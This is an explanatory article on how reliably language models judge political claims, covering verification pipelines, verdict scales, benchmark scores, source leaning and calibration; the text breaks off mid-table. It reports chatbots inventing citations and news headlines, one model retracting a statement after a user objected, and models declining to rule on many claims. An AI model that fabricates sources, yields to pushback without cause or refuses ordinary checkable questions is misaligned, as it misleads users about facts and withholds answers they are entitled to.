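# How reliable are language models' verdicts on political claims?

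## How does a language model reach a verdict on a political claim?

Fact-checking means assessing whether claims are true. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, do it by hand, and a single claim can take them hours or days. Automated fact-checking uses software for some or all of this work. The software is now usually a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, so anyone who asks a chatbot whether a senator's figure is right is doing automated fact-checking.

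A language model that judges a political claim, alone or as part of a larger system, is a *verifier*. Its *verdict* is the label it gives the claim, such as true, half true, false or not enough evidence. The *evidence* is the text or data the verdict is supposed to be based on. In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) divide the process into three stages: picking out claims that need checking, retrieving evidence, and verifying the claim against that evidence, which means giving a verdict and justifying it. A chatbot can give a verdict without retrieving any evidence, and its answer may look the same as one based on retrieved evidence.

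### What makes a claim checkable

A claim is checkable if readily available evidence could settle it. Guo and colleagues give "I woke up at 7 am today" as a claim that isn't checkable because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" as one that isn't because it expresses a taste. Some checkable claims, such as "water is wet", aren't worth checking. PolitiFact considers both whether a claim is checkable and whether it is worth checking. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), its staff don't check opinions, allow politicians some hyperbole, and look for statements that would make a typical listener wonder whether they are true.

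The same political topic can include both opinions and factual claims. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collects 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and excludes opinions and predictions. Under its guidelines, "cannabis should be legalized" is an opinion, while the statement that legalisation has helped to reduce opioid deaths is a causal claim that evidence can support or weaken.

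Checking a claim often requires knowing who said it and when. "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" cannot be checked without knowing that the speaker was running for president of Nigeria, and whether "Israel already had 50% of its population vaccinated" is true depends on the day someone said it. PolitiFact rules on the information available when the speaker made the statement. The AVeriTeC annotators likewise had to use documents from before the claim, since later ones can contain information that nobody had at the time. Some claims are only about whether someone said something. For example, a checker can establish whether Boris Johnson told journalists a certain thing without establishing whether it is true.

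### Three verdict scales

PolitiFact rates claims on six levels, but researchers who build tests for verifiers mostly use shorter scales. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used three labels for 185,445 claims that annotators made by altering Wikipedia sentences. AVeriTeC has a fourth label, because in real politics sources disagree and speakers mislead without saying anything untrue.

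| Scale | Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| | Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarifying or adding to |
| | Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context |
| | Mostly False | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| | False | Not accurate |
| | Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |
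| FEVER | Supported | Sentences from Wikipedia give strong reason to believe the claim |
| | Refuted | Sentences from Wikipedia give stronger reason to disbelieve it |
| | Not enough info | Nothing in Wikipedia settles it either way |
| AVeriTeC | Supported | The arguments and evidence back the claim |
| | Refuted | The arguments and evidence contradict it |
| | Not enough evidence | Suitable evidence is missing, or part of the claim stays undecided |
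| | Conflicting evidence/cherrypicking | Sources conflict, or the claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out context |

PolitiFact rates how accurate a claim is, while the labels *supported* and *refuted* describe only how it relates to a particular body of evidence. Guo and colleagues often prefer these labels because many systems never assess whether the evidence is sound.

The scales also treat missing evidence differently. PolitiFact has no label for it, and Adair puts the burden of proof on the person who made the claim. Under AVeriTeC's guidelines, annotators answer *not enough evidence* when nothing refutes a claim, even if the original fact-checker called it false, unless the claim is very unlikely. The same answer can be right on one of the two research scales and wrong on the other. For "Shakira is Canadian", the FEVER guidelines favour *not enough info*, because a Colombian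 singer might hold two citizenships. The AVeriTeC guidelines allow *refuted*, because so much is known about Shakira that a Canadian connection would have turned up.

AVeriTeC's fourth label covers both claims on which sources conflict and half-truths, which are literally accurate but mislead by leaving out something important. For example, "Alice has never lost an election" is a half-truth if Alice has only ever run unopposed. PolitiFact's nearest rating is probably Half True, which studies sometimes merge with other ratings. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) tested versions of the PolitiFact scale with five, three and two labels. The two-label version counts Half True as mostly true, so a model that labels a half-truth as true is marked correct.

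People don't always agree on these labels either. When a second set of annotators redid 100 AVeriTeC claims, their agreement with the first set was 0.619, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent verifier errors are probably disagreements of this kind.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose a verifier receives a claim that Donald Trump made about manufacturing in the first presidential debate of 2020, on September 29. Trump said, "I brought back 700,000 jobs," and added that Obama and Biden "brought back nothing." PolitiFact rated the statement False. Manufacturing gained about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, and 916,000 under Obama and Biden, counting from the start of the recovery from the Great Recession.

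The model first splits the statement into two assertions that each stand alone, that manufacturing employment rose by 700,000 under Trump and that it did not rise at all under Obama and Biden. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a small open model, Llama 3 8B, does this in five operations. It splits sentences, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores missing relations of time, cause or comparison, adds presupposed context, and checks that each piece is concrete enough to verify. If a pronoun or incomplete name is left in place, the piece is useless. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) gives the example "He has appeared in numerous films", produced by a splitting prompt designed for biographies. If the missing relation isn't restored, Trump's comparison with Obama and Biden becomes two unrelated numbers. Such mistakes affect the final verdict, and earlier studies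 conflict on whether splitting helps at all. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) hypothesizes that splitting helps only when each piece has its own matching evidence and a reliable label, which would explain the conflict.

The model next writes search queries. Searching for the claim itself may return little more than reports of the debate, so it is better to search for how many people worked in American manufacturing in January 2017, in February 2020, and at the low point of the recession. The model may miss evidence if it leaves out an important question. Schlichtkrull and colleagues looked at 20 AVeriTeC claims for which BLOOM-7b, an early open model, had written the questions, and found useful evidence in the search results for 9 of them. Using the human annotators' questions as queries would have raised the figure to 16. *The Automated Verification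 of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition between 21 verifiers, many of them built on GPT-4o or Llama 3 models. Several of the best teams considered generated questions essential to finding good evidence, and some improved further by searching in rounds, basing each query on earlier results.

Retrieving the pages introduces other kinds of error. *Show Me the Work* (2025) points out that standard search engines rank pages by relevance, and a page can be highly relevant to a claim without helping to verify it. The page can also be untrustworthy, or have appeared months after the debate. Even when the right page is found, the software may not extract its text correctly. One team in the 2024 competition found that this had happened with at least one needed document for 297 of 500 claims.

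The verifier then chooses passages, since it usually cannot use everything it has found. The first AVeriTeC system kept three sentences per claim. Two accurate passages can support different verdicts. One that counts jobs from Obama's first day in office includes the recession's losses and makes "brought back nothing" look defensible, while one that starts from the recovery shows 916,000 new jobs. Even the top four systems of 2024 typically took some snippets out of context. In samples of 20 doubtful answers from each system, the source pages supported all 20 for the best system and only 12 for the worst.

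Once the verifier has its passages, it assigns a label. Older systems used a fixed rule. The first AVeriTeC system marked each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and labelled a claim *conflicting evidence/cherrypicking* if its evidence included both support and refutation. The rule worked badly because passages that merely added context were often marked as refuting. Even with evidence gathered by people, only about 10% of the claims labelled *conflicting evidence/cherrypicking* deserved it. In current systems, a language model usually generates the label as part of its reply to a prompt. The prompt in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes the claim's originator, PolitiFact's six label definitions, a seventh option, "not enough information", and an instruction to give a label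 with a short justification. The seventh option lets the model abstain, or decline to rule.

For Trump's claim, a model could have both correct job figures and still answer Mostly False because some jobs did come back. Better searching will not prevent that error. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a test in which a single search found the complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, and more elaborate search strategies did not improve accuracy. The remaining errors arose later, in the handling of the evidence or in the automatic checks on the verdict.

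The explanation usually comes last, although the order varies. Sahitaj and colleagues had their models write a step-by-step analysis before the label and a short explanation after it. Guo and colleagues distinguish two qualities that readers easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it is convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the system actually reached its verdict. A model can also invent the evidence it cites. In the 2023 AVeriTeC tests, GPT-3.5 correctly labelled a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens as supported, but it quoted a nonexistent statement from the US Department of Agriculture.

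### Memory, web search and a chosen collection

GPT-3.5 had no search tool in that test, so it relied on *parametric knowledge*, which is what a model retains from training. A verifier in this set-up labels a claim without looking anything up, so it has no source to cite. Its information also stops at a fixed date (December 2023 for the Llama models that Sahitaj and colleagues tested), which may be recent enough for checking a 2020 debate but will not be for a speech given last week.

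*Retrieval* means finding documents by search and giving them to the model before it answers. A search of the open web can return information about recent events, but also unreliable pages. It can also find a journalist's fact-check of the same claim, which makes the task much easier. For this reason, some researchers, including Sahitaj and colleagues, block fact-checking sites, while others leave them open. A model with a search tool doesn't always show its sources. In tests by DeVerna and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash with search switched on gave a web address in only 14 of about 6,100 answers.

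The remaining set-up restricts retrieval to a collection chosen in advance. DeVerna and colleagues compared all three set-ups on PolitiFact claims. For GPT-4o and its search version, macro F1, a score from 0 to 1, was 0.26 on parametric knowledge, 0.76 with web search and 0.90 with a chosen collection. But that collection consisted of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, including the verdicts. When the system retrieved six summaries, the one for the claim being tested was among them 98% of the time. The 0.90 therefore mainly shows that a model can match a claim to an existing ruling, which is useful for recurring rumours but much less so for new ones.

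Checking claims against a collection of ordinary documents is harder. AVeriTeC supplies about a thousand web pages per claim, some of them deliberate distractors. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 53.2% accuracy with no evidence and InFact, a system built on the same model, at 72.4% with these pages. Even this test somewhat overstates the verifier's ability, because the organisers made sure the collection included the pages the annotators had relied on.

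### Accuracy and macro F1

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the reference label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the others, as is usually the case in fact-checking, because journalists tend to pick claims that look wrong. In the original AVeriTeC test set, 62% of claims are labeled refuted.

In a hypothetical example, a verifier labels almost every claim false in a set of 100, of which 80 are false, 10 are half true and 10 are true.

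| Correct label | Claims | Labelled true | Labelled half true | Labelled false | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Half true | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The verifier gets 82 claims right, so its accuracy is 82%. Answering "false" every time, without reading anything, would have earned 80%.

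*Precision* is the share of a verifier's uses of a label that are correct. Of the 98 claims it called false, 80 were false. *Recall* is the share of the claims deserving a label that received it, which for the true claims is 2 out of 10. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores across labels, here (0.33 + 0 + 0.90) ÷ 3 = 0.41. The 10 half-true claims count as much as the 80 false ones, so the F1 score of 0 on the half-true claims lowers the average substantially.

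In the 2024 competition, the team Papelo barred its verifier from using AVeriTeC's two rarer labels because the model chose them too often. The system scored zero on every claim whose correct label was one of those two, but it still finished fifth of 21 because systems were ranked by the share of all claims for which they had both the right verdict and adequate evidence.

DeVerna and colleagues left "not enough information" out of the macro F1 average because PolitiFact never gives that ruling. Under this scoring, a model that abstains on a false claim loses as much recall on *false* as one that wrongly calls the claim true, but abstaining doesn't lower its precision.

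## How often do model verdicts match those of fact-checkers and of other models?

In 2023 journalists at PolitiFact compared ChatGPT's answers with their own conclusions in 40 tests. In about half of them, ChatGPT made a mistake, wouldn't answer or came to a different conclusion. The free version they used had no information from after September 2021. Later models do better, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on whether they can find the fact-checkers' own article about the claim.

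### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's six ratings

DeVerna and colleagues ran a far larger test, published as a preprint in November 2025 and in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. Each model had to give PolitiFact's exact rating. The newest model dates from March 2025, so the results are for systems well behind those in use now.

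The table gives macro F1 for ten of the models. In the last two columns, the model also received six summaries of PolitiFact articles.

| Model | Memory only | Web search | Summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 | – |
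| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Without search, the models' macro F1 scores run from 0.14 to 0.38. Answering "False" every time would get a macro F1 of only 0.08, but its accuracy would be 31%, because PolitiFact rated 1,931 of these claims False. That is slightly higher than GPT-4o's accuracy without search, which was 27%. Part of GPT-4o's shortfall is probably due to abstention, since a model that declines to rule can't match any of the six ratings.

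PolitiFact's six-point scale makes the task hard, because a model that answers Mostly True when PolitiFact said True gets no more credit than one that answers Pants on Fire. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when the researchers collapsed the ratings into true and false. With all six ratings, it correctly identified only 10% of the True claims. A model can therefore score badly on the full scale and still be fairly good at telling true claims from false ones, which is all many people want from a chatbot.

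Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, did little better than standard ones. The gains, where there were any, averaged 0.06, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored slightly below Gemini 2.0 Flash. One would expect this if the models mainly lacked facts, since reasoning can't supply an employment figure that a model never retained.

Web search made a much bigger difference for the GPT models, adding 0.50 to GPT-4o's score and 0.35 to GPT-4o mini's. Both Gemini models scored lower with search than without it. DeVerna and colleagues think Gemini had trouble retrieving anything useful, which fits with how rarely it gave a web address. Whether a chatbot has web search is therefore a poor guide to how well it checks claims, which depends on what it searches for, which results it picks and how it uses them.

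### Did the models check the claims or look up the rulings?

The summaries in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment included PolitiFact's verdicts, so a model could score well without weighing any evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't support their broad conclusion that the key limitation of language models is access to the right information, rather than how they reason over it. They didn't test whether good evidence is enough, which would require removing the verdicts from the summaries or, better still, using documents from before PolitiFact ruled.

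Their figures give some reason to doubt the conclusion. The right summary was among the six for 98% of claims, so a program that picked it out and copied its verdict would have been about 98% accurate. GPT-4o was 86% accurate. The best combination, GPT-4o's search version with the summaries, reached 92%, and Llama 3.2 3B only 41%. Some of the missing answers were abstentions, but the models still failed to use a ruling they had been given. How a model uses its information clearly matters, at least for small models.

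The best combination recognised 64% of claims rated Pants on Fire, compared with 93% or more for every other rating. Retrieval also worked less well for these claims. The difference between False and Pants on Fire is whether the claim is ridiculous, which is hardly a factual question, so a model that answers False for a Pants on Fire claim has arguably made no mistake that a reader would care about.

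More material didn't always help. With the summaries, GPT-4o mini scored 0.89, while its search version scored 0.81.

Models with web search also did well partly because they could look up existing fact-checks. GPT-4o Search gave at least one web address in 3,932 of its answers (64%), and in 2,814 (46%) it linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. For GPT-4o mini Search, the counts were 3,861 and 2,691. A system that scores 0.76 with search is useful for finding out what PolitiFact concluded years ago, but that score probably overstates how well it would do on a new claim that no journalist has checked.

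### The leaning of the cited sources

The GPT search models cited fact-checking sites most, followed by news organisations and government sites. PolitiFact was the most cited source, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN were also cited often. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites for reliability, rated nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible.

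DeVerna and colleagues scored sites' political leaning from −1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans), based on who shared their links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. The cited sources clustered to the left of zero, with a peak at −0.3, PolitiFact's own score. The skew remained when the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

These scores describe a site's audience rather than its content, so a page of official statistics would count as left-leaning if mostly Democrats had shared links to that site. DeVerna and colleagues leave open the cause of the skew in sources. The models or their search tools may favour left-leaning sources, or reliable sites may simply have had more Democratic readers on Twitter. Showing that the verdicts are also skewed would require comparing a model's errors on claims by Democrats with its errors on claims by Republicans.

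### Other languages and topics

Most such tests use American political claims in English, but Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, assembled 61,514 claims in 30 languages. About a quarter of the claims are about politics, and the rest cover subjects such as health, the economy and armed conflict. They tested five models that are now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Mixtral) and found large differences between languages and between topics.

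GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. The accuracy figure must cover only the claims it did classify, since the two percentages add up to more than 100%. This implies that GPT-4o gave a correct verdict on about 42% of all the claims. The small Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate, at 63%, but it declined only 10%, which implies a correct verdict on about 56%. Accuracy alone doesn't show which model is the better fact-checker, because that depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does compared with no verdict.

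Saju and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 sort the claims by whether they were worded as fact or as opinion. The models made more errors on those worded as fact. All the claims were checkable, so "opinion" refers only to how the speaker put it. Politicians' statistics are usually worded as fact, so they may be harder for models to judge.

### What does agreement with a fact-checker prove?

A model's agreement with a PolitiFact rating is evidence that the model is right only if PolitiFact's judgment is sound and the model reached the same judgment independently. The lookup problem concerns independence. Soundness is harder to test because no higher authority rates fact-checkers.

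The AVeriTeC annotators didn't always agree on a label, although they all followed the same written guidelines. Fact-checking organisations don't share guidelines. Saju and colleagues point out that there is no common rating scheme, that labels such as "half true" are ambiguous for claims with several parts, and that some claims are both accurate and misleading. To compare organisations, they converted every rating into one of five labels. PolitiFact's Pants on Fire became False, and its Half True became Partly False/Misleading. Sahitaj and colleagues used only two labels and counted Half True as mostly true, so the same model answer could be right in one study and wrong in the other.

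A mismatch of one step, such as Mostly True for True, is weak evidence of a model error. A mismatch between True and False is much stronger evidence, because competent people rarely differ that far. A single accuracy figure for a six-rating scale combines both kinds of mismatch.

Some critics suspect that the tilt attributed to chatbots is real bias, whatever the usual authorities say. Just Facts, an American research institute, wrote its own test, which its president, James Agresti, describes in *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026). Agresti wanted to examine an argument that honest and harmless models will inevitably look left-wing. Just Facts put 100 multiple-choice questions to paid versions of ChatGPT (5.5), Gemini (Pro 3.1), Grok (4.3) and Claude (Opus 4.7). Some questions targeted falsehoods common on the left and others those common on the right.

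| Chatbot | Correct on questions targeting falsehoods from the right | Correct on questions targeting falsehoods from the left |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

This study has much to recommend it. Just Facts fixed its plan before asking any questions, took comments on the plan from three outside academics, used new accounts, and published the questions with documentation for each answer. It also worded the questions precisely. For example, it asked what share of households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The answer, from official data, is under 1%. A politician who quotes a much larger figure is often using a broader measure, and a checker who misses the difference will get the claim wrong.

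The comparison between left and right is less reliable. Just Facts chose the falsehoods, and the two groups of questions may not be equally difficult, so a model with no political leaning could do better on one group. Only ChatGPT's gap between the two groups was statistically significant. Many of the questions came from material that Just Facts had already put online, and Grok and Claude cited the institute's website in their answers. As with PolitiFact, the models may have looked up some of their correct answers.

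An answer key can contain a judgment, as a question about vaccines shows. Just Facts asked Claude whether the total death rate in the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines was higher among people who received the vaccine or the placebo. The answer in the key is "about the same". The rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group, but deaths were so rare that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Claude answered "vaccine" and, after a follow-up question, added that real-world evidence had later reversed the finding. Just Facts counts both statements as falsehoods. Whether the first is false depends on whether the question is about the recorded rates or about a statistically significant difference. Judging the second involves deciding how much weight studies outside the trials deserve. Another careful checker could rule differently on either statement.

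Even so, the choice of answer key seems to matter less than one might expect when questions are this precise. The chatbots still got 326 of 400 answers right under a key written by one of their critics. But only 46% of the sources they listed both existed and were valid support for the answer.

### Five models on the same claims

Models' verdicts can be compared with one another without knowing which are correct. In August 2026 Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking platform, published *Beyond Benchmarks*, a comparison of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5. Lenz may profit if people conclude that asking one chatbot is not enough, but it describes its method in detail.

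Lenz neutrally reworded 1,000 recent claims submitted by its users and asked five models to rate each one True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. All five could search the web. On 997 claims, every model returned a usable verdict. Claude Fable 5 initially returned no usable verdict on 145 claims, so Lenz used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, for those. The models were not unanimous on 63% of the claims, but most of the disagreements were small.

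| Widest gap between any two of the five verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 37% |
| One step, such as True and Mostly True | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps, such as True and Mixed | 123 | 12% |
| Three steps, such as True and Mostly False | 75 | 8% |
| Four steps, True and False | 34 | 3% |

The results for politics were close to the average. Verdicts differed on 66% of the 173 political claims, and by two steps or more on 25%. With so few claims, the 25% figure could easily be anywhere from 20% to 32%.

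The models disagree partly because they use the scale differently. Sonar Deep Research gave one of the three middle labels to 56% of the claims, while Gemini did so for only 16%. These two agreed on 49% of claims, the lowest rate of any pair, while Gemini and Grok agreed on 76%. When the majority verdict was True or False, it was unanimous about half the time, compared with only 5% of the time when it was Mostly True. People who label claims by hand also have trouble telling neighboring labels apart.

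If exactly one label is right for each claim, the models' disagreements set a minimum error rate. One model dissented from the other four on 246 claims, and two dissented on 274. On another 112 claims no label had a majority, so at least three of the five answers were wrong. That makes at least 1,130 wrong answers out of 4,985, or 23%. Assuming a single right label is strict, since True and Mostly True may both be defensible. The true error rate could also be higher, because five models with similar training data and similar search results can all give the same wrong answer.

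Lenz deliberately left out an option to abstain. In early trials some models refused to judge certain claims while others always gave a verdict, and Lenz argues that a refusal can't be compared with a confident mistake. It also argues that a refusal gives the user no result, and that models could still signal doubt through a confidence score, though they rated their confidence 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers. The point about comparison is reasonable, but learning that nobody knows is also a result, and often a useful one. If the available evidence doesn't settle a claim, the prompt offers no correct answer, and the models' forced choices may differ arbitrarily. Some of the 63% may therefore come from the missing option, but the study doesn't show how much.

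### Asking the same model again

A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Researchers often suppress this randomness, as DeVerna and colleagues did by setting the "temperature", which controls it, to zero. Lenz did the same where the provider allowed it. Their results therefore show little about how often an ordinary user would get a different verdict by asking again.

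Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, ran 12 political statements 160 times each through GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The repeated runs don't test whether verdicts change, because the researchers told the models in advance whether each statement was true. The models only had to find support in ten named news outlets and write something persuasive.

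The text of the answers and the sources they cited did vary. Proma and colleagues scored how similar each model's answers to the same statement were, treating 0.5 as moderate similarity. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.62, Claude 0.58 and Gemini 0.45. The models mostly invented the headlines they cited. Of 4,096 complete citations from GPT-4o mini, 3,990 resembled nothing that a news search returned, as did 1,795 of Claude's 1,805. The search looked at only ten results per headline, so it may have missed some real articles, but surely not thousands. GPT-4o mini and Claude also cited left-leaning outlets such as the *Washington Post* and CNN clearly more often than right-leaning ones such as Fox News. A user who asked one of these models about the same statement twice might well have received the same conclusion with different invented headlines.

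Verdicts can also change over time or when a user objects. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that began regularly putting claims to chatbots in February 2026, found that some chatbots corrected their errors days later while others repeated them. In the exchange about vaccine trials, Just Facts objected to Claude's remark about real-world evidence, and Claude withdrew the remark and thanked the questioner for the correction. Such agreement is weak evidence, because a person with the opposite view might have obtained the opposite concession.

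### America.gov changes its answers

A chatbot's operator can also change its verdicts. On September 29, 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a US government website with a chatbot that answers from official sources. Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok helped develop it, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026).

Weissert and two Associated Press colleagues reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026) that the website's chatbot at first contradicted several of Trump's claims. It found no sign in official sources of fraud that changed the 2020 result, and it attributed recent warming largely to human emissions. Its answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. When asked about the 2020 election again, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer political questions. It gave the same reply when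 the reporters asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

The news agency AFP confirmed the change by comparing the chatbot's answers, as reported in The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). On September 29, the chatbot used federal assessments to answer a question about widespread fraud in the 2020 election. On September 30, it replied to the same question, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."

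Reports conflict on how far the change went. CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale found that by September 30 the chatbot also declined to say whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). AFP found that on September 30 the chatbot still rejected the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. The two questions differed in wording and perhaps in timing, so both accounts may be accurate.

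The cause isn't established either. AFP found it unclear whether officials had altered any settings, though some headlines state that the White House made the chatbot stop. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated. The timing and uniform wording of the refusals suggest a new instruction or filter, since the federal records behind the original answers had not changed overnight. If so, the chatbot still had its information about the election but stopped giving it out. Accuracy measured on September 29 would have been out of date the next day.

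### Chatbot audits before the 2026 midterms

Several organisations tested chatbots on news and elections in 2026, using newer models than those in the PolitiFact study. They mostly checked the chatbots' answers to questions rather than their ratings of politicians' claims. The error rates vary greatly, largely because the organisations asked different questions.

The most favourable results come from short factual questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports in February. The best got over 90% right in multiple-choice form. They did 11–13% worse when they had to answer freely. Chatbots usually answer freely, so this is a reason to trust multiple-choice results like those of Just Facts somewhat less.

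For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims that were spreading online. The chatbots repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time. Since NewsGuard picked only false claims in circulation, this rate is not an estimate of how often chatbots are wrong in general.

Forum AI found flaws in 90% of the election answers it audited from four chatbots. *Introducing NewsBench*, which it published in May, describes the full audit, in which experts judged 12,542 answers to 3,136 prompts. Forum AI counted an election answer as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party, or cited an outlet controlled by a foreign state. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers overall and nearly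 52% of Grok's. More than half of all the election answers must therefore have been flawed only in their slant or sources. Where the answers were biased, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and Grok mostly leaned right. Just Facts found the same pattern with a very different method, which makes the pattern more credible, although neither organisation had a neutral way to decide what counts as slanted.

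Some audits examined practical help for voters. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots, in which the rate of basic errors reached 48%. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT and Google AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions, even as accuracy improved.

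Dewey Square Group studied seven chatbots and search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and the study became widely known through an NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In October the error rate was 5.1% across all voter questions and 13.9% for questions about how, when and where to vote. The 5.1% figure comes from *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage. These figures don't depend on a rating scale, because a registration deadline has one correct answer in an official document.

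Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Some errors were harmless, but 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

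## Does a model's stated confidence tell you when it is right?

*Calibration* is the match between a verifier's confidence and how often it is right. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A reader could then accept its verdicts at 95% and look further into those at 60%. In most tests, though, models state more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

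### Four kinds of confidence

Users mostly see a chatbot's confidence in its wording. For example, "this is false" sounds surer than "this appears to be false". Researchers measure this by having people sort answers into definite and hedged ones. The wording doesn't include a probability, so nobody can say how often a verdict of "appears to be false" should be right.

To get a stated confidence, you ask the model to give a verdict and then the percentage chance that the verdict is right. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage as text, just as it generates the verdict, and the number may not reflect a calculation.

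Before writing each word, a language model computes a probability for every word that could come next. If the prompt asks for a verdict of true or false, software can read the probability of each verdict. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all words that mean "true", do the same for "false", and usually subtract the second total from the first. With 0.80 on true and 0.15 on false, the certainty score is 0.65. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes a variant that shows the model its finished answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "True". Many commercial chatbots don't reveal these probabilities.

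Measuring agreement across repeated samples requires no such access. The researcher asks the same question ten times with randomness on, and if eight answers are "false", agreement is 80%. Wang and colleagues use a related test. Their model explains a claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and a second model scores how far the explanations contradict each other. Given "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that has retained the right answer tends to mention Canberra in both explanations. Agreement measures only how stable a model's answers are, and a model can repeat the same mistake all ten times.

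The four measures of confidence can differ for a single verdict. A model might write "this is false", state 95% confidence, put a probability of 0.70 on "False", and answer "false" in only six runs out of ten.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the verdicts into groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

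E = Σ (n ÷ N) × |a − c|

Here N is the number of verdicts, n is the number in a group, a is the share of the group's verdicts that were right, and c is the group's average confidence. Suppose a verifier gives 100 verdicts, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
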